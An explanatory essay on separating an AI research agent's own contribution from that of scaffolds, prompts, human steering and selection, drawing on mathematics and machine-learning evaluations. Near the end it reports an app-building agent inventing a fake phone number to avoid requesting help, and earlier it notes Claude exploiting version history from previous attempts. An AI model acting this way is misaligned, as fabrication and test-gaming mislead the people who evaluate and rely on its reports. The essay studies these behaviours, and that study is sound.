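# Judging whether an AI agent's research output reflects its own capability

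## What an agent run consists of and whose work it can contain

An AI agent is a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps, with software that lets it search the web, run code and keep files. Researchers now give these agents whole research tasks, and the agents return proofs, experiments and finished papers. But people built the software, wrote the instructions, often replied while the agent was working, and decided which result to show. A good paper is therefore weak evidence of what the agent could have done alone until someone traces its ideas, corrections and judgments to their sources. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system, and a researcher in the field publicly doubted that people had guided the search as little as the company suggested.

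### The parts, and where a result can come from

The model is the trained language model, which on its own only turns text into text. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model: standing instructions, tools, memory, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back in. The model and scaffold together make the agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. The operator is the person or team who sets the task, starts the work and may reply along the way. A run is one attempt, from the first instruction to the final output.

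Whatever comes out of a run can draw on six sources:

- the model, which may work something out during the run;
- the scaffold, whose instructions and tools carry the know-how of the people who built it;
- the prompt, in which the operator sets the question and sometimes hints at the answer;
- interventions, meaning anything a human does to the run after it has started;
- selection, meaning human choice among outputs: rejecting answers, stopping at a good one, or reporting only the best run;
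- material that the model recalls from its training data or that the agent looks up.

### An invented run

Suppose an ecologist is puzzled that microphones left in a forest overnight pick up far fewer owls than volunteers hear when they visit the same sites. She writes a two-paragraph prompt for an agent, attaches the recordings and the volunteers' counts, and mentions that the gap looks worse near the river. Before the agent starts, she has already supplied the question, the data and part of a hypothesis.

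Small changes of wording at this stage can change which question the agent chooses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which the agent picks its own question and the human sets only the broad area. While the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent proposed studies of caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data. With the same model, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions concerned societal problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of pollutants in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. Still, someone who read only the water paper would not know that a person had steered the agent toward such problems.

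The scaffold now adds text that the ecologist may never see. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that an agent's starting context comes partly from the task, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. In the owl run, for example, the standing instructions include a rule to test every explanation on sites left out of the first analysis. If the agent later catches a mistake this way, whoever wrote the rule deserves part of the credit. A colleague has also installed a "skill", a text file on how to clean up forest recordings. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes skills as a way to make a scientist's tacit craft portable. Even Fujimura's system, which was kept deliberately plain and had no custom orchestration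 code, came with about 7,300 words of instructions and another 2,400 on how to formulate a research question.

Scaffolds also compensate for models' weaknesses, and a fix that helps one model can do nothing for the next. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once, so engineers added resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

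The model then drafts a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and revises, over anything from a handful of steps to thousands. After an hour, the owl agent reports that river noise drowns out faint calls. It may have inferred this from the recordings, followed the operator's remark about the river, remembered a paper in its training data, or opened a web page that explains the effect. Evaluators call it contamination when the answer, or something close to it, is in the training data or in a source the agent can reach.

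According to Google DeepMind, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not published the answer. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with his team's hypothesis at the top. He first thought that someone had compromised his computer, so he emailed Google, which replied that it had not accessed it. That reply covers only one possible source of the answer. His description of the problem may also have narrowed the range of explanations, and earlier papers may have made the answer easier to find.

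Long runs need subagents and a record of earlier work. The owl agent starts three subagents, which are copies of the model with narrower jobs. One reads the literature, one checks the site maps, and one tests the detection software. The agent also keeps a progress file. Anthropic compares such a file to lab notes and stresses recording failed approaches so that later sessions don't repeat them. Most of this material is the model's own work, but a run can also take in work from elsewhere. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. A second model may also contribute, and calling the resulting paper the work of "the model" then leaves out a contributor. Fujimura's research agent sent its five best questions to a critic, which was a different model. In all five evaluation runs, the critique changed how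 the agent compared or measured things, but never which question it chose.

The operator's first reply is "continue", sent after a usage limit has stopped the run. This is a nudge, a short message that urges the agent on without adding content. Her second is "are you sure about the counts?", and the agent finds that it has counted some owls twice. This also looks like a nudge, but she sent it because she had noticed something odd, so it carried a judgment. In her third, she asks whether the volunteers and the microphones cover the same hours. They don't, because the volunteers come at dusk, when the owls call most, while the microphones sample the whole night. The agent reworks the analysis and most of the gap disappears. Her third message was steering, human input that adds content or direction.

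Operators' involvement in real runs ranges from almost none to constant. During Fujimura's five evaluation runs, the research agent received 14 fixed messages to resume and five relayed reviews, but no research advice. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude through more than 110 drafts of a theoretical physics paper and found his expertise essential for judging whether the work was accurate.

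Last, someone decides what counts as the result. The ecologist has run the agent three times. In one run it blamed faulty microphones, and in another it stopped at the river. She picks the third, tones down its conclusions and writes it up. A headline crediting an AI agent with solving the owl puzzle would be partly true, since the agent did the analysis, but the ecologist supplied the key idea and chose which run to report.

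*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives an unusually candid account of this last stage. The two researchers built a pipeline of six agents and took four ideas through it, one of which became a paper accepted by a conference for AI-authored work. People chose the ideas after asking the source papers' authors for their views, and ended most of the failed experiments. On the conference's checklist, the researchers rated the writing as at least 95% AI, with the human role limited to a final check and minor copy-editing. Their account also describes two rounds of joint editing, one to temper overoptimistic claims, and calls human intervention necessary for quality. The rating may well be right by word count, but that measure misses how much judgment it takes to tone down a claim, even when only a few words change.

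For the same reason, a single label for a whole result tends to mislead. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result for which the human authors worked out the first cases by hand, GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and guessed a general formula, and a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2 independently derived the formula and proved it after about 12 hours. Neither "human-proved" nor "AI-proved" describes this result well. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted work in information theory, recommends describing the principal components separately, and adds that a human checking an AI's lemma does not change the lemma's origin. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) instead looks for inflection points, moments when the research changes direction, and sets out what the human and the AI each contributed to them. The owl run has at least one inflection point, the question about hours,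 which takes up a single line of a very long record.

### Why research is harder to judge than a test

Much of this matters less when the task has an answer key. The examiner sets the question, a program or a marker compares the output with the known solution, and the run ends when the agent submits. The agent may still cheat or look things up, but nobody has to ask who chose a good problem or who recognized that the answer was right. In open-ended research, both of these tasks are part of the work, and often the hard part.

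Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting full papers. The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. When automated reviewers objected, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but a further run with another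 model and scaffold failed in similar ways.

These were failures of judgment about what would settle the question, whether a result was good enough, and when to give up on an approach. An experienced supervisor can supply that judgment in one sentence, such as "your dataset is too small, go back to the first idea." So in open-ended work, even a very short intervention can replace the ability being tested, and its length is a poor measure of how much it contributed.

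Newer agents can at least make these decisions unaided. In Fujimura's October 2026 runs, the agents chose their own questions and took all five to a finished, revised paper. AI reviewers placed most of the papers at or near workshop level but gave low marks for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they found that a reader could have partly guessed the main answer from the study's setup. Fujimura identifies choosing a question that matters as the system's weakest point. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the pattern fits the earlier experiment, with agents having progressed further in carrying out research than in judging what is worth studying. It also fits Google DeepMind's observation that agents produce ideas easily while testing them stays slow. When an agent produces more candidate ideas, the result depends more on whoever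 chooses among them.

### Two ways to get it wrong

People can wrongly credit the agent with human work, as in the owl headline, or wrongly blame it for a faulty tool or setup. If the ecologist's audio software had crashed on every long file, the agent would have failed, and she might have concluded that it could not do ecology.

The second error is common even on tests with answer keys. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less constrained scaffold. In their work on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test for agents. When they dropped those tasks, the average rate at which agents solved a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

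Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, often involves a human removing obstacles. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this help blurs the line between the agent's achievement and the human's. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and they intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or an infrastructure crash. The fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it already had, which they counted against it. A harder case arose in the shadowing experiment on the two unpublished papers. The agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject, along with a list of what they would do with more time, and the researchers gave them another 24 hours. This was fair if the aim was to see the agents' best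 work, but it also meant that a human decided the work was not finished.

Scientists who make the first error will expect an agent to work as well for them as it did under expert supervision. Schwartz got his physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, but someone without his training might not catch the same mistakes. Scientists who make the second error will dismiss an agent that only needed a working file reader to succeed.

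Whether a run reflects the agent's own capability matters more to forecasters, because many predictions of explosive AI progress assume that agents will take over AI research, with people delegating whole projects and judging only the results. If the successful runs depended on an expert's corrections, the expert's time is still the bottleneck and the forecast rate of progress is too high. The forecast rate is too low if a broken scaffold caused the failures.

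For safety evaluators, the second error, mistaking a bad setup for a weak model, is usually the more dangerous. They want to know what a model could do when used skillfully, and a missing tool can hide this. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which adding the missing tools raised performance by more than 10%. An evaluator who makes this error may clear the model for release, and someone else may then build a better scaffold for it. The first error, mistaking an expert's skill for the model's, also matters because it leads evaluators to overestimate what a novice could do with the model, and they may then put scarce safeguards in the wrong place.

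## Stating which capability is being claimed

Both errors are easy to make when nobody has said exactly what the agent is supposed to be able to do. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about, and Weil deleted the post. The same evidence would have supported a claim that GPT-5 could find solutions a specialist had missed.

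### A claim with blanks

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), writes the general claim as a template: some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields of mathematics, given some amount of money and human supervision, with some success rate and some level of quality. Two people who fill in each "some" differently can argue at length without disagreeing about any fact. Tao adds that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and any contamination.

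First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has published enough detail to fill the blanks in. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems on ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. Each system had 24 hours and got no human help once it had started. Expert referees then graded the proofs, and a proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The same experiment supports both of these claims:

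| Blank | Filled in generously | Filled in strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Any of four systems, three of them scaffolds built by academic teams | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one plain prompt per problem |
| Expense | About $9,100 in model use | $117 |
| Human supervision | None during the run; experts then look for a good proof among up to four | None during the run; experts then check one proof |
| Quality | Passed by the referees | Passed, with no missing or incorrect references |
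| Success rate | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Most of the gap comes from the quality row. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five problems, but the referees found faults with the references in four of those proofs. Someone who only needs to know that a lemma is true could use all five. A journal editor would object, because several solutions to one problem borrowed from the problem-setter's earlier paper without citing it, which the organizers would have called plagiarism in a human submission.

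The table leaves out the choice of tasks, which also affects the success rate. Before the test, the organizers had tried the candidate problems on several other models, and none of those models solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes. The rates therefore apply to problems that other models had already failed to solve in that time, and the same systems might do better on the lemmas that come up in ordinary research.

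### The model, the scaffold and the team

When people say "the AI", they can mean at least three things. The first is the model with a plain scaffold, such as an ordinary chat program or a general-purpose agent that anyone could use for any task. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt is an example, and its score is the best guide to what a mathematician would get by opening the program and asking.

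A claim can also be about the model with its best scaffold. ProofCouncil, which a mostly academic team built largely around the same GPT-5.5 Pro, received passing grades on six of the ten problems at a cost of $3,186. It gave no answer to one of the other four because of a technical fault. It also called models from Google and Anthropic, so its score doesn't reflect one model's capability alone. In First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil got nine problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for the batch, and Astra, called once per problem, cost $36. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that the two also differed in their models and tools, so the two-problem gap doesn't measure what the scaffold added.

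The third possibility is that the capability belongs to a team of people and agents. In February 2026 OpenAI tried First Proof's first batch with a model that was still in training, and judged that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the human supervision as "limited". The researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked the model to expand proofs after expert feedback, passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. The five proofs are good evidence of what its researchers could do with that model in a week, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that with other entrants, too, the organizers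 sometimes could not tell an AI's own work from that of mathematicians "guiding or coaxing it", and for the second batch they ran every system themselves.

A claim about what a person and AI models achieved together is legitimate if it is labelled as one. Akiyama (2026), in *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*, describes a computer-checked proof as "human-directed and LLM-led". Akiyama chose the problem, set the objective and gave "continuing instructions" to several OpenAI and Anthropic models. The computer check supports the theorem regardless of who found the proof. But "continuing instructions" could cover anything from "keep going" to the central idea, so the label alone doesn't support a claim about what the models could do without Akiyama.

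### What an agent can do and what it usually does

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open conjectures. With one attempt each and a fixed budget, it resolved two. The evaluators then made further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different agent configurations, which raised the total to five. On one conjecture, the agent succeeded in all four attempts, which cost between $154 and $249 each. On another, it succeeded once in three attempts, and that success took 41 hours and cost $617. The agent can prove both conjectures, but a mathematician could reasonably expect the next attempt to produce a proof only for the first.

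The same gap appears in a smaller experiment. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, twice on the first batch, with a different base model each time. According to most of the experts consulted, one run solved four problems and the other five. The paper's summary reports six, the total from taking the better answer to each problem.

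Best-case results are the right evidence for some purposes. Kapoor and colleagues argue that what agents achieve only under favorable conditions may soon become widespread, so institutions need to hear about it early. One success is enough for such a warning but not enough to show reliability, so they also recommend reporting figures such as the success rate per dollar. A scientist deciding whether to rely on an agent needs those figures most, because someone has to check every failed attempt that looks like a success. Best-case capability and reliability can differ widely. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. This is a remarkable list of what the model can do, but it also implies that a typical attempt failed.

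### Whether the scaffold belongs to the capability

Evaluators disagree about whether a good scaffold reveals a model's ability or adds to it. Those who count the scaffold's contribution as part of the model's ability point out that a model can't act without a scaffold, so using a plain one is also a choice, and often a poor one. People who want results will use the best scaffold they can get, and a warning based on tests with a weaker one may come too late.

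*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues against crediting an AI with the intelligence of whoever designed its scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which agents must find their way through unfamiliar, game-like environments. Its creators found that they could raise scores by packing a scaffold with human instructions, or even by hand-picking its tools, without improving performance on anything else. Their official leaderboard therefore focuses on systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It excludes scaffolds tuned to particular environments and scaffolds built for ARC-AGI-3 in general.

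Much of this dispute goes away once we specify the scaffold. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia as a loop in which one part generates a proof, another checks it and a third revises it. The loop is not specific to any theorem and will be just as available for the next problem, so it makes sense to count it as part of what the agent can do. Suppose instead that someone builds a scaffold for the owl puzzle, with a standing instruction to compare the microphones' schedule with the volunteers'. The agent would solve the puzzle, but only because the builder had solved it first, and it would be no better at a puzzle about bats.

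The objection fails if it is extended to every scaffold, because even a rule to check citations carries some human knowledge. The early-warning argument is also limited, because if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the software for each new task, it is the engineer's understanding that improves, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) puts it. A forecaster who wants to know whether agents will soon do research without such engineers should leave out task-specific scaffolds. A safety evaluator may still have to include them, because if anyone can download an expert's scaffold that lets a novice do something dangerous, the danger is the same regardless of whose knowledge the scaffold contains.

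Some scaffolds fall in between. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why a scaffold made for ARC-AGI-3 can beat a general agent even when both already have the relevant information about the environment. The specialized scaffold makes the model keep a written description of how the environment works and leads it through a more structured series of prompts. The general agent could also keep such a description, but it has to decide to. The two differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters, but it does show that a builder can contribute judgment about how to work without supplying any facts about the task. In open-ended research, that judgment is part of the ability under test, so a claim about an agent with this kind of scaffold should mention that the scaffold prescribed the method.

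ProofCouncil is another mixed case. Its builders designed it for writing proofs, but they had not seen the First Proof problems, and the same code had to handle ten areas of mathematics, so it could not contain the answers. Its score supports a claim about proving research lemmas with that scaffold, but is almost no evidence of an ability to choose which lemma to prove. An evaluator can classify any other scaffold by checking whether the builder finished it before seeing the task and whether it works, unchanged, on tasks the builder never had in mind.

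### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales that summarize how much supervision an agent had as a single level. A high level of autonomy doesn't mean the work is good. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it performs. For example, the agents that produced the two rejected machine-learning papers worked with very little help but still failed.

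*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) distinguishes five levels by how researchers work with AI. At Level 0 they use none. At Level 1 they put questions to a chatbot, and at Level 2 the AI writes code or text but doesn't run it. A Level 3 agent carries out a task and waits for the next one. A Level 4 agent runs its own series of experiments for hours or days, and the longest session lasted more than 20 hours without human intervention. Even at Level 4, the researcher brings the idea, outlines a plan that includes failed approaches and promising directions, and reviews the work from time to time to correct its course. The scale measures how much of the work the agent carries out between human inputs, but not how much those inputs contribute.

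For Aletheia, Feng, Trinh and colleagues instead rate the finished result on two axes. A letter records whether the core mathematics is primarily human (H), an essential collaboration (C) or essentially autonomous (A). A result counts as H if talking to an AI leads mathematicians to a key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research would never have happened without the AI. A number from 0 to 4 records the result's significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. They rate one paper, on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as A2 (autonomous and publishable), and their autonomous solutions to Erdős problems as A0 or A1. None of their results reached levels 3 or 4. By November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* could list the Riemann hypothesis among major AI-assisted results.

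The owl run would get different ratings on the two scales. The agent carried out a long analysis with occasional steering, which is Level 4 on Zimmer's scale. But the ecologist had the decisive idea, so the result could be no higher than C on the Aletheia scale.

The same letter can also cover opposite divisions of labor. Two of the Aletheia papers are rated C2. In the first, on systems of interacting particles, the agent supplied the strategy and several key lemmas, and the human authors worked out the details and found simpler proofs. The second started from an Erdős problem the agent had solved. The humans proved a more general version and asked a Gemini model to generalize it further. The model proposed a generalization with a rough argument, and the humans extended it again and wrote the rigorous proof. A reader who wants to know whether AI can plan a proof would learn much more from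 the first paper.

For this reason Feng, Trinh and colleagues add a human-AI interaction card, a short table that lists, in order, what the humans asked or did and what each AI system returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the A2 paper has three human entries, one request for each of three types of mathematical group, each followed by a fully correct solution. The card makes the A rating easy to understand and shows that humans divided up the problem. It doesn't show what Aletheia's scaffold contributed, even though Gemini Deep Think, which has the same base model without that scaffold, failed on all three prompts.

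Cards can also leave out selection. The card for Aletheia's First Proof runs lists the copied problem text, the agent's response, a fixed prompt that asked for a final check, and the response to that prompt. Feng, Jung and colleagues state that no human intervened while the agent produced its solutions, but they then chose a preferred solution for each problem, partly using their own expertise. They disclose this in the text but not on the card. They also discuss a borderline case, in which a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point and the AI makes the argument more rigorous. They lean toward calling the result autonomous if the question contained no mathematical ideas and the full transcript is available. But they acknowledge that, at this level of difficulty, it takes an expert to know which point to ask about.

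Scales for whole research systems can hide even more. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) bases its levels on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to accept the result. Humans keep that authority at Level 2, so the level includes both coding assistants and pipelines that draft entire papers. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes how one team used AI to develop a language model, rates different kinds of work separately. On its five-level scale, running experiments reached Level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm stayed mostly at Level 2, so an average would misrepresent both.

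AI companies now report figures of this kind about themselves. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic has said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work and is not fully autonomous in any part the company measured. Anthropic published only totals, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls for a breakdown by type of task. Without one, a reader can't tell whether Claude leads most of the debugging or some of the decisions about what to study next.

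## Setting up a run so that outside help is small and visible

Abouzaid and colleagues compare First Proof's first two batches and list the AI systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The problems were similar, and the difference came from decisions an operator can make before any run: who starts the system, what the prompt reveals, whether the scaffold can still change, when people may step in, how much time and money the agent gets, and who grades the result.

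### Who runs the system

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published the first batch of *First Proof* (2026), ten questions they had already answered. They posted the answers in encrypted form and gave the public about a week to attempt the questions. They asked for complete transcripts but did not require them, and they had no formal grading scheme. In their own trials, they gave each model one attempt and sent no follow-up messages, although they expected a conversation to produce better answers.

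According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved two of the ten in those trials. Outside groups with elaborate scaffolds proved one more, while Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. Stronger unreleased models could explain the gap, but so could help from people. The magazine also reported that the rules barred human mathematical input, but the organizers didn't enforce any rules on how people took part, and several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

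OpenAI's account of its own entry shows how hard it is to reconstruct a run that involved suggested retries, expert feedback and human selection. Because the model was still in training, the entry came from a series of versions. An early version solved two problems, and OpenAI believed that later ones solved at least three more. When researchers suggested retrying an earlier strategy, they could pass one version's progress on to the next. In its announcement, OpenAI refers to "some attempts" and "some problems" without identifying them, and the prompts it published are examples that "aim to simulate" the original exchanges. OpenAI also initially judged its proof of Problem 2 likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and outside analysis.

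In the second batch, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. Each scaffold team handed over a finished program. The organizers started it on a fresh rented server that accepted incoming connections only from the organizers' address, collected the solutions and logs, and shut the server down. The teams could influence the result only through what they had written beforehand. For ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, this was a short prompt from OpenAI asking for a complete and rigorous proof, and the organizers used the prompt unchanged for all ten problems. They allowed themselves to fix only minor typesetting errors in the solutions.

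Teams could use only publicly available models and had to let the organizers publish their code and logs, so the second batch provides no evidence about unreleased models like the one OpenAI entered in February.

### The question and the prompt

A run can measure search instead of reasoning if the answer is already in print, as with the Erdős problems that GPT-5 had supposedly solved. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They call this method shadow evaluation. The research question in one paper was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" down into traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The question in the other was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model that predicts from tables less accurate.

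Trying a question on a commercial chatbot can leave a copy with the provider, so keeping the answer off the web is not enough. When the First Proof organizers tried out questions for the first batch, they turned off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. For the second batch, they let contributors try candidate problems only on services that retained nothing. This ruled out a trial of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they were about to test. The trials they did run turned up two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results, and the organizers dropped both.

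Such checks can miss a published result that is close to the answer. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, contributed a variant of his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands, worded so that nobody could apply the theorem directly. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. The organizers had asked every contributor to describe what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it was. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. His statement helps readers see that the three successes show skill at adapting a proof more than at finding one.

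Unpublished questions also expire. The persona paper has since come out, so an agent with web access could now look up its findings.

The wording of a question can give away part of the answer. Schwartz's problem was to prove that a certain lower limit equals the square root of 3, so the solver didn't have to find the number. In other problems, the solver had to decide whether a statement was true. On two of these, Momus, a scaffold built at Princeton around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove the wrong answer. A prompt that began with "prove that" would have hidden this weakness.

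Hints are harder to spot in a longer prompt. The two NeurIPS teams wrote the questions for the agents and tried not to point to promising paths. Yet in the prompt for the alarm, the team explained why the usual methods fall short, listed four special features of these models, and told the agent to base its contribution on what made them different. The team added that a detector that ignored the four features would be "leaving signal on the table". The agent tried signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and wrote a paper arguing that they offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that those signals fail, so the hint may have wasted the agent's time. The prompts may also have made the agents look more insightful. Both teams noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the teams' own early ideas,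 but those ideas may have come through in the prompts they wrote.

An operator can show the prompt to someone who knows the answer and ask which sentences narrow the search. The operator should then remove each of those sentences or record it as a human contribution. The operator should also check what the prompt requires the agent to do. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to hand in a paper and had no option to give up, and Kirgis and colleagues think this may have pushed one of them into writing up a negative result.

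### Freezing and rehearsing the scaffold

An operator who edits the scaffold during a run can add what they have just learned from the run. First Proof prevented this in its second batch by requiring finished code. According to Nature, the team behind ProofCouncil had tuned it beforehand on other problems from the wider mathematical community, which sent in 30 within days.

Kirgis and colleagues chose OpenClaw, an open-source, general-purpose scaffold, and made only changes that would suit any machine-learning project. But they did dry runs on the same two papers they later used for the real test. The agents committed to an approach too early in these runs, so the team added a rule that they explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had done enough. The rule isn't specific to personas or tables, but the team wrote it after watching agents fail on those questions.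 It did not solve the problem, and even if it had, the team would have needed a run on a fresh question to show whether it helps in general.

Without rehearsals, evaluators can mistake a bad configuration for a weak model. In an early rehearsal, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, and the team switched to Claude Opus 4.8. In two more rehearsals, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote inscrutable papers. It often timed out at the highest reasoning setting, so the team chose a lower one.

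One fault still surfaced late, perhaps because the two pilot runs on these papers had used no reasoning. OpenClaw mishandled the digital signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the agents' sessions. The last rehearsal should therefore use exactly the settings of the real run, preferably at full length. Momus had similar trouble in First Proof, where at least four of its calls showed signs of a timing fault that corrupted the runs. Its score may therefore understate what it can do.

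Even a well-rehearsed scaffold may limit a model's performance. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, at the "ultra" setting, in which several agents work together. This agent found and used a dataset with real shifts, whereas the OpenClaw agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise it failed in much the same way. Its experiments were too small, it contributed nothing new, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

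The repeat makes it unlikely that the first agent failed only because of OpenClaw. But the second agent received nearly the same instructions, so a flaw in the prompt could have misled both. The team also spent less time preparing Codex and changed both the model and the scaffold, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

### When people may step in

Long runs break down for reasons unrelated to research, and banning all human help would count these failures against the agent. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend letting people remove incidental obstacles if they record when, why and how they did it. Before the run, the operator should write down what help is allowed, because almost any help can seem fair once people have seen a disappointing draft.

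The team intervened three times in the shadow evaluations. First, it changed the scaffold so that after a crash, the session reset and a short note about the error pointed the agent back to its files. This happened 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the persona run. The resets supplied no ideas, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time, so if anything they put it at a disadvantage.

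The other two interventions came after the agents had submitted drafts. One was the 24-hour extension, which lengthened the run from five days to six. The other was a request to rewrite both papers because the prose was unreadable. Noticing that problem is part of a researcher's job, so the request supplied some of the judgment being tested.

Reviewers rejected both papers despite the interventions. The persona agent spent nine of its extra hours testing a new method, which failed, and the reviewers still found both papers hard to follow after the rewrite. If they had accepted one, readers would have had to work out how much of the success to credit to the team. The team could have written a rule in advance that automatically gave the extension to any agent whose own reviewer still rejected the draft at the deadline.

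Technical failures need a rule too. On Problem 6 of First Proof's second batch, OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until ProofCouncil ran out of time, and it produced no answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry and earned the top grade. The organizers found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned that grade as well. That would have given it seven passes instead of six and a lead over ChatGPT of two problems instead of one, so the decision about who got a retry mattered about as much as the scaffold.

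When agents predictably need a certain kind of help, the scaffold can provide it. For example, agents often stop long before their time is up. Kirgis and colleagues cite PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, where someone manually told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. In the Codex run, they automated this step. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, a second instance of the model reviewed the paper, and a loop passed the review to the agent and restarted it. With this setup, no human decides when to nudge the agent, and later runs can be nudged in the same way.

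### Telling the agent that help counts against it

Operators also have to decide whether to tell the agent that they are counting its requests for help. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent building their iPhone app that they would judge it on avoidable human inputs, but that it could freely hand over certain tasks, such as the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They reasoned that the agent might otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should, and perform below its ability.

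Apple's review form then required a phone number. The agent had asked for help with login details, but this time it invented a number, one reserved for use in fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the fake number only when it went through the logs. Kapoor and colleagues think their instruction may have encouraged the invention. Inventing the number did better on the measure they had described to the agent, since it avoided a request for help.

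A research project offers many more such opportunities, and most would be harder to notice. If the ecologist's agent doesn't know how sensitive the microphones are, it can ask her or make up a plausible figure, and the run will look more autonomous if it makes one up.

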